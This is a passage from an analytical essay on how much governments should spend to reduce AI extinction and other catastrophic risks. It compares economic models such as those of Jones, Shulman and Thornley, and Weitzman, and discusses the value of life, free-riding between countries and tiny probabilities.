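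On these assumptions, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. That is about $4.7 trillion a year in the United States, more than 60 times the security spending that Mueller and Stewart tested. The table shows how this result varies as he changes one assumption at a time. The figures come from his draft of 17 March 2025.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
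|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 percent | 0.67 percent |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent | 0.39 percent |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 percent | 1.20 percent |
| Only 20 percent of the risk is removable | 5.9 percent | 0.93 percent |
| A year's GDP removes only 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 percent | 0.93 percent |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 percent | 0.78 percent |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 percent | 0.62 percent |
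| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 percent | 0.56 percent |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. He drew the risk from between 0 and 2 percent, the share of that risk that could be removed from between none and all, and the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When he let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best amount was zero fell to 12.8 percent. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones keeps his main claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered.

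The simulation percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. He drew every risk between 0 and 2 percent equally often, so the 33.1 percent doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that safety spending is a waste.

People should spend nothing when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's approximation, this happens when the following product is less than 1:

share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years of spending × value of removing all the removable risk

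He measures the last term in years of GDP. He values a life at about 120 years of consumption once people are ten years older, and half a percent of that gives a baseline of 0.6. The product is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so people should spend. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the last term falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so they should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing at the baseline risk if money is five times less effective.

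### Ten years of spending for the price of one

The middle term in that product, the factor of ten, looks like a mistake. Ten years of spending lower the risk about ten times as much as one year does, at least while the sums are small. But they also cost ten times as much, and the cost side of Jones's equation seems to include only one year. Without the factor of ten, the baseline product is 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero.

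A simple comparison of costs and benefits supports the same conclusion. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost. Using the $56,000 consumption figure instead of GDP lowers the cost to $88,000, still far more than the benefit.

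Jones appears to have mixed two units. He counts ten years of GDP as 1 when measuring how well money works, but leaves the value of life at 180 years of consumption, which is 18 ten-year periods. With matching units, spending would be worthwhile at the baseline only if a year's GDP could remove about 80 percent of the removable risk, instead of half. The best amount to spend would probably also be zero in most of the 10 million runs.

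That would invalidate the 15.8 percent figure, but it wouldn't show that the world spends enough on AI safety. The baseline curve gives a very pessimistic estimate of what small budgets achieve, because it assumes that noticeably reducing the risk takes trillions of dollars. On that curve, an extra $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 8 million, which is worth about 40 cents per dollar spent.

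The short formula implies something very different at today's budgets. Charities and the two government institutes spend about $660 million a year, or $6.6 billion over a decade. A 1 percent increase would cost $66 million and, if effectiveness is 0.01, lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. Across 340 million Americans, that reduction is worth $3.4 billion, or about $50 for every dollar spent. With matching units, the formula's 1.8 percent becomes 0.18 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or about $54 billion a year. That is roughly 80 times what charities and the institutes spend now.

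Both assumptions are in the same paper, and the right budget depends on which is closer to the truth. People usually do the cheap and effective things first, as Mueller and Stewart say about security, so the next billion dollars probably does better than the baseline curve implies, though nobody has shown how much better.

### The tournament forecasts in dollars

Two groups in the 2022 tournament made forecasts that can be used instead of Jones's 1 percent. Multiplying each group's average yearly risk by $3.4 quadrillion, the value of all American lives at $10 million each, gives the expected yearly loss for the United States.

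| Forecast | Average yearly risk | Expected loss a year | Share of the risk that $1 billion a year must remove | Share that $75 billion a year must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 20,000 | $170 billion | 0.6 percent | 44 percent |
| AI experts | 1 in 2,600 | $1.3 trillion | 0.08 percent | 6 percent |

The expected loss is the value of removing the whole risk, so it is a ceiling on sensible spending and far too high as a budget. But even using the superforecasters' estimates, a $1 billion program would have to remove only a small part of the risk to justify its cost. A program as large as the whole expansion of homeland security would have to remove nearly half of the risk, about the share Mueller and Stewart assumed for terrorism.

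The table also overstates the loss if the danger comes late. The forecasts run to 2100, and at a 3 percent discount rate a death in 2090 counts for about 15 percent as much as a death today.

In Jones's model, as he solved it, the superforecasters' risk estimate of about 0.05 percent over ten years is low enough that the best amount to spend is zero. With the experts' estimate of about 0.4 percent, the best amount is around 5 percent of GDP. The two groups could accept every other assumption Jones makes and still disagree by more than a trillion dollars a year about how much to spend.

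### An ordinary cost-benefit case

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, catastrophic-risk researcher Carl Shulman and philosopher Elliott Thornley use the kind of calculation that a US agency would make for a road safety rule. Both write as longtermists, people especially concerned with humanity's distant future. But they argue against appealing to the vast number of future people, because that would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny cuts in risk, which voters wouldn't accept. So they ask how much spending is justified if future generations count for nothing.

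Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. Such an event would kill at least five people in nine, and some Americans will die of other causes first, so an American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is about 1 percent. They note that this is ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

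Their package of safety measures would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. Most of it is for pandemic defenses, including vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risks and another $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

They assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. To support this, they imagine every way the world could be, given what we know, and think the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand of these worlds.

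Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves an average of 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything up front and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. At a 7 percent discount rate, that reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the $400 billion cost. About 80 percent of the benefit, $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today.

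Nearly every choice in this calculation is conservative by the paper's own account. Its best guess is that the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefit more than five times the cost. With a higher value for a life and a 3 percent discount rate as well, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. The calculation also leaves out foreigners and any disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people.

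But the calculation depends on how much the package cuts the risk, and the thought experiment isn't evidence for that figure. The package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, so the assumed cut of 0.1 points leaves little room for error. If Ord's figures are right, the assumed cut would remove about 5 percent of the risk. If the true risk is 0.1 percent a decade, the package would have to remove all of it.

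The pandemic measures have better support. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A pandemic that bad happens about once a century, so the chance each year is about 1 percent. Cutting that to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. The baseline comes from counting real pandemics, though people can dispute whether the measures would remove a fifth of the risk. There is no similar record to support the $10 billion for AI. Under the same cautious assumptions, that spending would have to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by about 1 in 65,000 to be worth the money.

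Shulman and Thornley count future generations only through what living people would pay to help them. Some living people care about their descendants enough to pay for projects that would mainly help those descendants, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on such projects. Shulman and Thornley compare this with how the Justice Department counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

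### Average and marginal benefits

A critic commenting online on a draft objected that the $400 billion package passes only on average, and that a government doesn't have to buy all of it. Suppose the best $100 billion lowers the risk by 0.07 percentage points and the other $300 billion lowers it by 0.03. By the paper's method, the first part is worth $452 billion and the second is worth $194 billion, which is less than it costs, so a sensible government would buy only the first part.

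A government can use the average benefit only to judge whether the whole program is better than no program. To choose the right size, it needs the marginal benefit, which is the benefit from the last few dollars spent.

Shulman and Thornley's own example of how safety measures overlap strengthens the objection. They imagine a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

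The authors replied that their figures were deliberately cautious. With more realistic ones, they thought, each measure in the package would plausibly pass by itself. They have since added the larger estimates to the paper. They also pointed out that an unbiased speculative estimate is just as likely to be too low as too high.

The reply is fair, but it gives up the main attraction of the original calculation, which was that readers of the cautious version had to accept only a very small effect. The claim that every part of the package passes depends on the paper's best guess of 0.5 percentage points, or something near it, and also on a guess about how that effect divides among a dozen or so projects. People who have spent years worrying about catastrophes may also overestimate how much their favored measures would help. This possible bias doesn't make the estimates wrong, but it is a reason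 for an agency to ask for evidence on each project.

### The guess about what money achieves

All of these calculations, including Mueller and Stewart's, rely on guesses about what the spending achieves, because nobody has measured it. The next table compares the guesses.

| Calculation | Money spent | Share of the risk assumed to disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and Stewart | $75 billion a year | 50 percent of the risk of terrorism |
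| Shulman and Thornley, cautious version | $400 billion over a decade | 5 percent of the risk of global catastrophe |
| Shulman and Thornley, best guess | $400 billion over a decade | 27 percent of the same risk |
| Jones, baseline | One year's US GDP, about $30 trillion | 25 percent of the risk of extinction from AI |

Estimates of how much spending reduces risk differ enormously. On Jones's baseline curve, $75 billion would remove about 0.09 percent of the risk from AI. Mueller and Stewart credited the same sum with a percentage reduction in the risk from terrorism over 500 times as large. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure implies that each dollar saves more than ten times as many American lives as it does on Jones's curve. These calculations concern different dangers, so spending needn't be equally effective against them, but no data on any of the dangers explains the gaps.

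Mueller and Stewart chose a figure that favored the spending they were criticizing. The spending still failed the cost-benefit test, so their conclusion would also hold if the true figure were lower. Shulman and Thornley support the package they evaluate, and they assume an effect of 0.1 percentage points, a fifth of what they believe it to be. The result would also hold if the true effect were larger, but a reader who doubts that the package would achieve even 0.1 points can reject their conclusion without error.

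### Would people want to build it at all?

Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether people should want them to. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The economists compare futures with and without transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year and AI poses no danger. Transformative AI raises that growth to between 5 and 40 percent a year, but it might kill everyone at the start.

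They calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction that a typical person would accept in return for the faster growth. As in Jones's 2024 paper, the answer depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. The next table gives their results when people discount the future at 3 percent a year.

| Growth with transformative AI | Highest acceptable risk if each doubling of income adds the same well-being | Highest acceptable risk if well-being levels off |
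|---|---|---|
| 5 percent a year | 8.7 percent | 1 in 183,000 |
| 30 percent a year | 45 percent | 1 in 87,000 |

Growiec and Prettner consider the right-hand column more realistic because studies of people's choices suggest that people strongly dislike risk. On those figures, a typical person would refuse transformative AI unless it were almost perfectly safe. They also examine a danger that builds up as people consume more. In that case, someone whose well-being levels off would never want the technology, even if it made the economy grow by 40 percent a year.

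The tiny numbers in the right-hand column come more from the very low level of consumption at which life has no value in the model than from the dislike of risk. The results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, so the consumption of a person who now consumes $47,000 a year would have to fall to about $1 a year before life stopped being worth living. If well-being levels off as consumption rises, that person already has nearly everything that money can provide, so even limitless wealth would be worth almost no risk.

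That assumption conflicts with how people value their own lives. In the right-hand column, it makes an extra year of life worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption. The left-hand column implies about 11 times, much closer to the roughly six times that the surveys behind Jones's 2024 paper suggest. If well-being levels off but a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, the highest acceptable risk at 30 percent growth is about 8 percent. Someone who accepted the tournament experts' 3 percent estimate would then choose to build transformative AI, while someone who put the risk at 10 percent would still refuse.

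Growiec and Prettner seem to have softened their conclusion. In the abstract of the original paper, they said that a typical person would in some cases prefer not to develop transformative AI, and that current safety efforts were "vastly insufficient". The abstract they posted with a revised version in April 2026 leaves out the first claim and the word "vastly".

They also work out what people would pay to make transformative AI safe. They use only the case in which each doubling of income adds the same well-being, because it gives lower figures. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, a typical person would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. This is plausible because, when consumption grows by 30 percent a year, losing seven-eighths of it sets a person back by about seven years. After that, they are richer than today and still getting richer quickly.

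The result is therefore a poor guide to what a government should spend in an economy that grows by 2 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner convert a related figure, 92 percent of consumption to prevent certain extinction a century from now, into $17.3 trillion a year for the United States. Spending that much would leave Americans with 8 percent of their current consumption, which would be bearable only with the extraordinary growth that AI is supposed to bring but has not yet brought.

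### What the government pays to stop asteroids

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, agrees with Jones that society should invest much more in reducing the danger from AI, but she doubts that his calculation shows what people are willing to pay. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from risks such as car crashes, which kill people one at a time, so Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths.

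For a closer comparison, Chevalier looks at asteroids, which can also kill people everywhere. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path, in a mission called DART. By her rough count, the United States spent less than $2 billion on defending the planet from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. She uses a deliberately generous total of $3 billion. She puts the yearly chance that an asteroid destroys the country, or a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the spending has halved it. Over ten years, that cuts the risk by 12 in a million:

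$3 billion ÷ (340 million × 0.000012) = about $0.75 million per life

Jones's figure for a life ten years from now is $7.5 million, ten times as much. Yet asteroid defense is popular, and in a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA shouldn't do it. She suggests that people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or that they may find very small probabilities hard to judge. That difficulty would be greater for AI, where the probability itself is in dispute.

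The estimate is rough. About two-fifths of Chevalier's 2.4 in a million comes from asteroids that would destroy a city, which she counts as if they would kill everyone in the country. Leaving them out raises the cost per life to about $1.2 million. She also counts only ten years of benefits, although the ability to deflect asteroids should last much longer. Counting thirty years would lower that cost to about $0.4 million.

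Neither correction resolves the main difficulty, which is again the gap between average and marginal benefits. Chevalier's $0.75 million is the average cost of saving a life. A government that valued a life at $10 million would gladly save one for $0.75 million, and it might then stop because the next asteroid project would do little good. Unless more money would have kept saving lives at the same cost, the low average doesn't show that the government undervalues them. Chevalier makes that assumption openly and says that the implied value of a life would be higher without it.

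Counterterrorism spending is an even stronger reason not to infer the value of a life from past budgets. Stewart and Mueller estimate that the rise in homeland security spending cost between $64 million and $617 million per life saved. By that estimate, the same government paid at least 85 times as much to save a life from terrorists as to save one from asteroids. Both budgets probably depended more on what frightened voters and Congress than on how much they thought a life was worth.

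Chevalier's evidence counts against any forecast that governments will act on Jones's numbers. When she wrote, Congress and the president had kept funding for asteroid defense in their 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk.

### Free-riding between countries

If the United States prevents AI from killing everyone, about 96 percent of the people it saves live in other countries. Those countries benefit whether or not they help pay, so each has a reason to let others pay.

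This has already happened with asteroids. The European Space Agency is spending about $400 million on Hera, a follow-up to DART, and Chevalier estimates that the European Union spends about half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States. No other country spends a meaningful amount.

Suppose a safety program costs $10 billion and prevents an expected loss of $20 billion worldwide. If the value people put on their lives rises in proportion to income, each country's share of the benefit is roughly its share of world output. The United States would get about a quarter of the benefit, or $5 billion, and Britain about 3 percent, or $600 million. The world as a whole would gain twice what the program costs, but neither country would gain enough to pay for it alone. If every country paid in proportion to its benefit, each would gain more than it paid.

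The critic of Shulman and Thornley's draft raised the same problem. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government values a life at about a fifth as much, so the $646 billion benefit would shrink to about $26 billion, far below the $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley use a similar case to argue that countries should share costs. A measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but a group of countries could afford to split the cost.

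Their replies to the critic also mention the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to Sunstein, American officials had calculated that the restrictions would be worth the cost even if the United States acted alone, and worth much more if others joined. The cheaper AI safety measures may also be worth the cost to a country acting alone. If the superforecasters are right, a $1 billion research program would pay for itself by removing 0.6 percent of the risk to Americans, even if other countries contributed nothing.

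Free-riding by other countries is a bigger problem for delay than for research spending. If the United States pays for research, other countries can use the results at no extra cost to Americans. If it slows its own AI companies, Chevalier warns, other countries may speed up to take the business, especially poorer ones that need the growth more.

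## Can expected value guide spending when the loss is vast and the odds are guesses?

Shulman and Thornley calculated that a cut in risk of only about six in ten thousand would justify spending $400 billion, counting only Americans. The required cut is far smaller if future generations count too. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that at least 10 million billion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasts as long as the planet stays habitable. At $10 million a life, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth $100 billion.

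When the loss is that large, the test can't reject anything. Nobody can rule out that a given research grant, chip tax or speech lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, or that it raises the chance by the same amount, so passing the test is no evidence that a measure is worthwhile. Mueller and Stewart could reject security spending because their losses had a ceiling and the number of attacks needed to break even was absurdly high.

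### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists studying climate change ran into the same problem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem: when people know little about a danger with no obvious upper limit, the expected loss can grow without end.

Whether expected value can guide spending depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. A $1 trillion disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening adds $10 billion to the expected loss. If each tenfold increase in cost makes a disaster 100 times rarer, the next size up adds $1 billion, the one after that adds $100 million, and the total never passes about $11 billion. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster only ten times rarer, every size adds another $10 billion, and the total keeps rising as larger disasters are included.

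Weitzman, a Harvard economist, explained why ignorance produces the second kind of danger. Suppose some harm follows a bell curve. If an analyst knows the curve's center and width (standard deviation), an outcome six widths above the center has a 1 in 1 billion chance. If she has to estimate both from five past observations, the true curve could be much wider than they suggest, so the chance of an outcome six estimated widths above the estimated center is about 1 in 370. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

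In Weitzman's model, each further step toward ruin hurts more than the last, because people who have almost nothing suffer badly from losing a little more. This harm grows faster than its probability shrinks. Strictly, the infinite quantity is the value today of one extra dollar guaranteed in the future, since that dollar might arrive in a ruined world.

Weitzman kept the total finite by assuming a level of consumption so low that it amounts to the end of civilization. He tied that level to a number resembling the value of a statistical life, but for a whole civilization. With the degree of risk aversion in his examples, the most that people would give up to remove a risk completely is:

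Share of consumption = (probability × value of survival) ÷ (1 + probability × value of survival)

The value of survival is a multiple of yearly consumption. Valuing a life at $10 million makes that multiple about 180, while Weitzman's example uses 1,000.

| Probability of the catastrophe | Survival worth 180 years | Survival worth 1,000 years | Survival worth 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 64 percent | 91 percent | 99.99 percent |
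| 0.5 percent | 47 percent | 83 percent | 99.98 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 percent | 9 percent | 99 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.02 percent | 0.1 percent | 50 percent |

At the ordinary value of a life, removing a 1 in 1 million risk of death is worth about $10 to someone who consumes $56,000 a year. If survival is worth a million years of consumption, removing the same risk justifies giving up half of all consumption. The right value for a civilization lies between these two values or beyond them, and nobody can observe it. Weitzman hoped at best to estimate it within a factor of ten.

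Weitzman thought it indefensible to treat small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero. He would set such risks aside only when solid knowledge limits the damage. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to say that a large asteroid strike is extremely unlikely. Countless natural mutations have never produced a plant that overruns everything, which is some reassurance about genetically modified crops. He saw no such reassurance about emitting greenhouse gases faster than perhaps ever before.

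His list of other possible catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems". In 2009 he felt that none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, though he admitted that this might be little more than intuition. By his criterion, AI now looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because there is no long record or settled theory to limit the worst case.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but not its assumptions. He concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

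Expected value gives implausible advice if losing everything counts as infinitely bad. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. An infinite loss would justify paying even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 100 billion billion. Nobody would pay at those odds, so Nordhaus prefers to treat losing everything as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

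For the expected loss to be infinite, the tail must also be heavy enough, given how much people dislike risk. Nordhaus looked for such a tail in the economic history of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, which included wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices. Severe declines were common, but the largest were rare enough to keep the expected loss finite, unless people dislike risk about twice as much as Weitzman's examples assume.

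Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem includes no policies. An asteroid too big to deflect is a terrible prospect, but it shouldn't affect the budget for deflecting asteroids. Likewise, an AI safety program should get credit only for the disasters it could prevent.

He illustrates a useful check with earthquakes. Planners deciding how far from a fault people may build calculate the best distance counting only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then add those that happen once in a thousand years, then once in ten thousand. If the best distance soon stops changing, the rarest earthquakes don't matter much. If it keeps growing, there is no best distance, and cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

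For AI, the sequence ends, because AI can't kill more people than there are. An analyst who counts only living Americans reaches a finite total, but nearly all of it comes from the last step, extinction. On the forecasts described earlier, accidents killing 50 people account for about 1.5 expected deaths a year and extinction for 17,000. So the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the answer still depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody has measured.

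Nordhaus's historical evidence doesn't help here because no such record can include an extinction. All 188 countries still had an economy to measure afterward.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that he cared much more about the basic idea than about its mathematical form. Economists can choose among several formulas for the damage from extreme heat. The formulas agree about mild warming, but some call for much deeper emissions cuts than others. He also noted that Nordhaus had criticized the extreme results of a formula for well-being that Nordhaus himself uses in all his models.

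Weitzman's infinite loss is a product of his assumptions, but he is right that the results are sensitive to such assumptions. The economics of AI has the same weakness. In Growiec and Prettner's analysis, a typical person would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction under one common formula for well-being and a 1 in 87,000 chance under another.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even when the loss is finite and its probability is agreed, a government can make the wrong choice if it applies a cost-benefit test to each danger separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) uses a simple example to show why.

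A hypothetical society consumes 100 today and faces two catastrophes that are certain to happen at some future date, each of which will cut consumption in half. If it averted both, it would consume 100 on that date. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both today and on that date. Considered separately, each catastrophe is worth 40 percent of consumption to avert, so both projects pass a cost-benefit test.

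| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption on the later date | Total loss of well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 100 | 25 | 5.00 |
| Avert one | 65 | 32.5 | 4.62 |
| Avert both | 42 | 42 | 4.73 |

Averting only one catastrophe is best. Paying for the first project leaves society poorer, so another 35 percent cost hurts more. Averting the second catastrophe is then worth only 33 percent of what is left.

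Other dangers can also make a project more attractive. In the example, people would pay 33 percent to avert one catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40 percent if they also faced the other, because they would expect to be poorer and a further loss would hurt them more.

Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven real dangers, using numbers they call speculative. Considered alone, each danger would be worth more to avert than it costs. But with moderate risk aversion, a government should avert only five, leaving out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With strong risk aversion, it should avert the climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They also construct a case in which the best plan leaves out the project that looks best when judged alone.

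AI is not among the seven, and adding it could change the results for the others only if the spending on it were large. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.13 percent of US output a year, too little to make anyone noticeably poorer, so the ordinary test works. It wouldn't work for Jones's 15.8 percent, and might not for a long delay. A government that spent that much on AI would have to reconsider whether it could still afford its defenses against pandemics.

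### Can the value of a life be added up to extinction?

The $3.4 quadrillion loss in earlier calculations is 340 million lives at $10 million each. A 1 in 1 million yearly chance that every American dies poses the same risk to each person as a hazard that kills 340 random Americans every year. Each person would pay the same $10 to remove either risk, for a total of $3.4 billion. That total is a sound measure of what people would pay for their own safety.

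People also care about things that outlast them. After the 340 deaths, families and the country would carry on, while extinction would also kill everyone's children and destroy whatever people hoped to leave them. Someone who would pay to protect those things would pay more than $10. Weitzman, too, thought a civilization was worth far more than ordinary estimates of the value of a life imply. But Chevalier cites the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who questions whether extinction would be bad at all.

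The calculation fails when the risk is large, because the value of a statistical life reflects only small risks. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, expect that people would pay much more than that value to escape certain death. They also mention a "dead anyway" effect, in which people who are likely to die have less reason to save money and will spend more on safety. A person who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will kill everyone should therefore value safety more highly than the official figures suggest.

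The value assigned to a life can also change which danger ranks first. Martin and Pindyck compare a virus that kills 5 percent of people about once every 50 years with nuclear terrorism that cuts consumption by 5.5 percent about once every 25 years. If a life is worth seven times a person's lifetime consumption, people would give up 27 percent of their consumption to stop the virus and 15 percent to stop the terrorism. If a life is worth three times lifetime consumption, they would give up 13 percent to stop the virus and 14 percent to stop the terrorism.

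### Are the probabilities tiny?

Bostrom's 2009 article *Pascal's Mugging* describes a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. He asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger sum. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the promised sum until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet worthwhile. Critics of spending on extinction risk say the case for it works the same way, so that money goes to whoever imagines the largest disaster.

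One answer is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. With a cutoff, though, the result depends on how analysts divide up the danger. A disaster with a 1 in 5,000 chance is above Buffon's cutoff, but if they list ten ways it could happen, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance, all ten fall below it.

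The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a different difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Someone certain to live one more year is offered a 99.9 percent chance of ten years instead. Accepting looks sensible, and so does accepting the next offer, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 such offers, the chance of living at all is below 1 in a billion trillion. Anyone who wants to avoid this has to refuse some offer that looks just as good as the ones before it.

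The argument about AI doesn't depend on resolving this paradox. Shulman and Thornley put the average American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next decade at about 1 percent, and they say it is often enough for the risks to exceed some low value. Their figure also covers nuclear war and pandemics, but even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100 is 38 times Buffon's cutoff. Elicited probabilities like these are unreliable, but they aren't tiny like the probability that the mugger is telling the truth.

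Shulman and Thornley also describe sacrifices a government might demand if it counted enormous numbers of future people. It might pay researchers high salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the world and trained to restart civilization.

The reply about 1 percent applies only to the probability of the disaster, and the probability that a particular program prevents it is much smaller. The $75 billion program would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 45,000, and a $1 billion program would break even at 1 in 3.4 million. Both reductions are below Buffon's cutoff.

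Small effects are normal in safety work, though. An American's chance of dying on a ten-mile car trip is around 1 in 10 million, and most people still wear a seat belt. But engineers have measured how many deaths seat belts prevent, and nobody has measured how much a speculative research program changes the chance of extinction. The objection about tiny probabilities is strongest when someone has chosen a figure for a program's effect because it is too small to dispute.

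### Sunstein on worst cases

Mueller and Stewart took the idea of probability neglect from Cass Sunstein. His 2002 article draws on an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20. People would typically pay $1 when the chance of the loss was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. When the threat was a painful electric shock, they would pay $7 and $10. Dread of the shock made people almost indifferent to how likely it was.

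If people react this way to a shock, they will probably react the same way to the end of the world. Sunstein also warns, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), that people can ignore a danger entirely when no recent example comes to mind. Reactions to terrorism after 2001 fit the first mistake, and reactions to AI before 2026 might have fitted the second.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein examines the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. He calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general, because almost any action could have an awful result, and avoiding all such actions would mean giving up most of what makes life better. But he thinks the rule may be reasonable when the worst case is catastrophic and officials can't assign it a probability, or when the danger has a heavy tail.

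Even then, he says, officials must consider the precaution's cost. Cost distinguishes the AI measures from one another better than the probabilities do. A $10 billion research program would cost each American about $30 once, and preparing for the worst case at that price seems reasonable even without an agreed probability. A year's delay that costs $3 trillion would cost each American about $9,000.

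Delaying AI may also mean missing a hugely good outcome. Sunstein calls such outcomes "miracles" when their probability is unknown, and describes them as the mirror image of worst cases. An AI that ended aging, as in Bostrom's model, would be one. Anyone who insists on avoiding the worst possible result of building AI needs a reason to give less weight to the best one.

### Limits on acceptable risk

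Regulators in several industries avoid part of this argument by setting an acceptable-risk limit. Mueller and Stewart used one against counterterrorism spending, since an American's 1 in 3.5 million yearly risk of dying in an attack is lower than risks from chemicals that regulators leave alone. Some well-known limits are:

| Field | Limit |
|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | A neighbor's risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be at most a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year |
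| Airliners | A failure that would destroy the plane should have a probability of about 1 in 1 billion for each hour of flight |
| Chemicals at US waste sites | A person's added risk of cancer should be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million over a lifetime, or roughly 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 70 million a year |
| British industry | A risk to the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is intolerable, and one below 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable |

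Even the British system of risk limits includes a cost-benefit test, because a company whose risk falls between the two limits must keep reducing that risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

The superforecasters' estimate of a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of extinction by AI falls between the British thresholds and is 100 times the American nuclear goal. The AI experts' estimate of 1 in 2,600 is above the upper British threshold.

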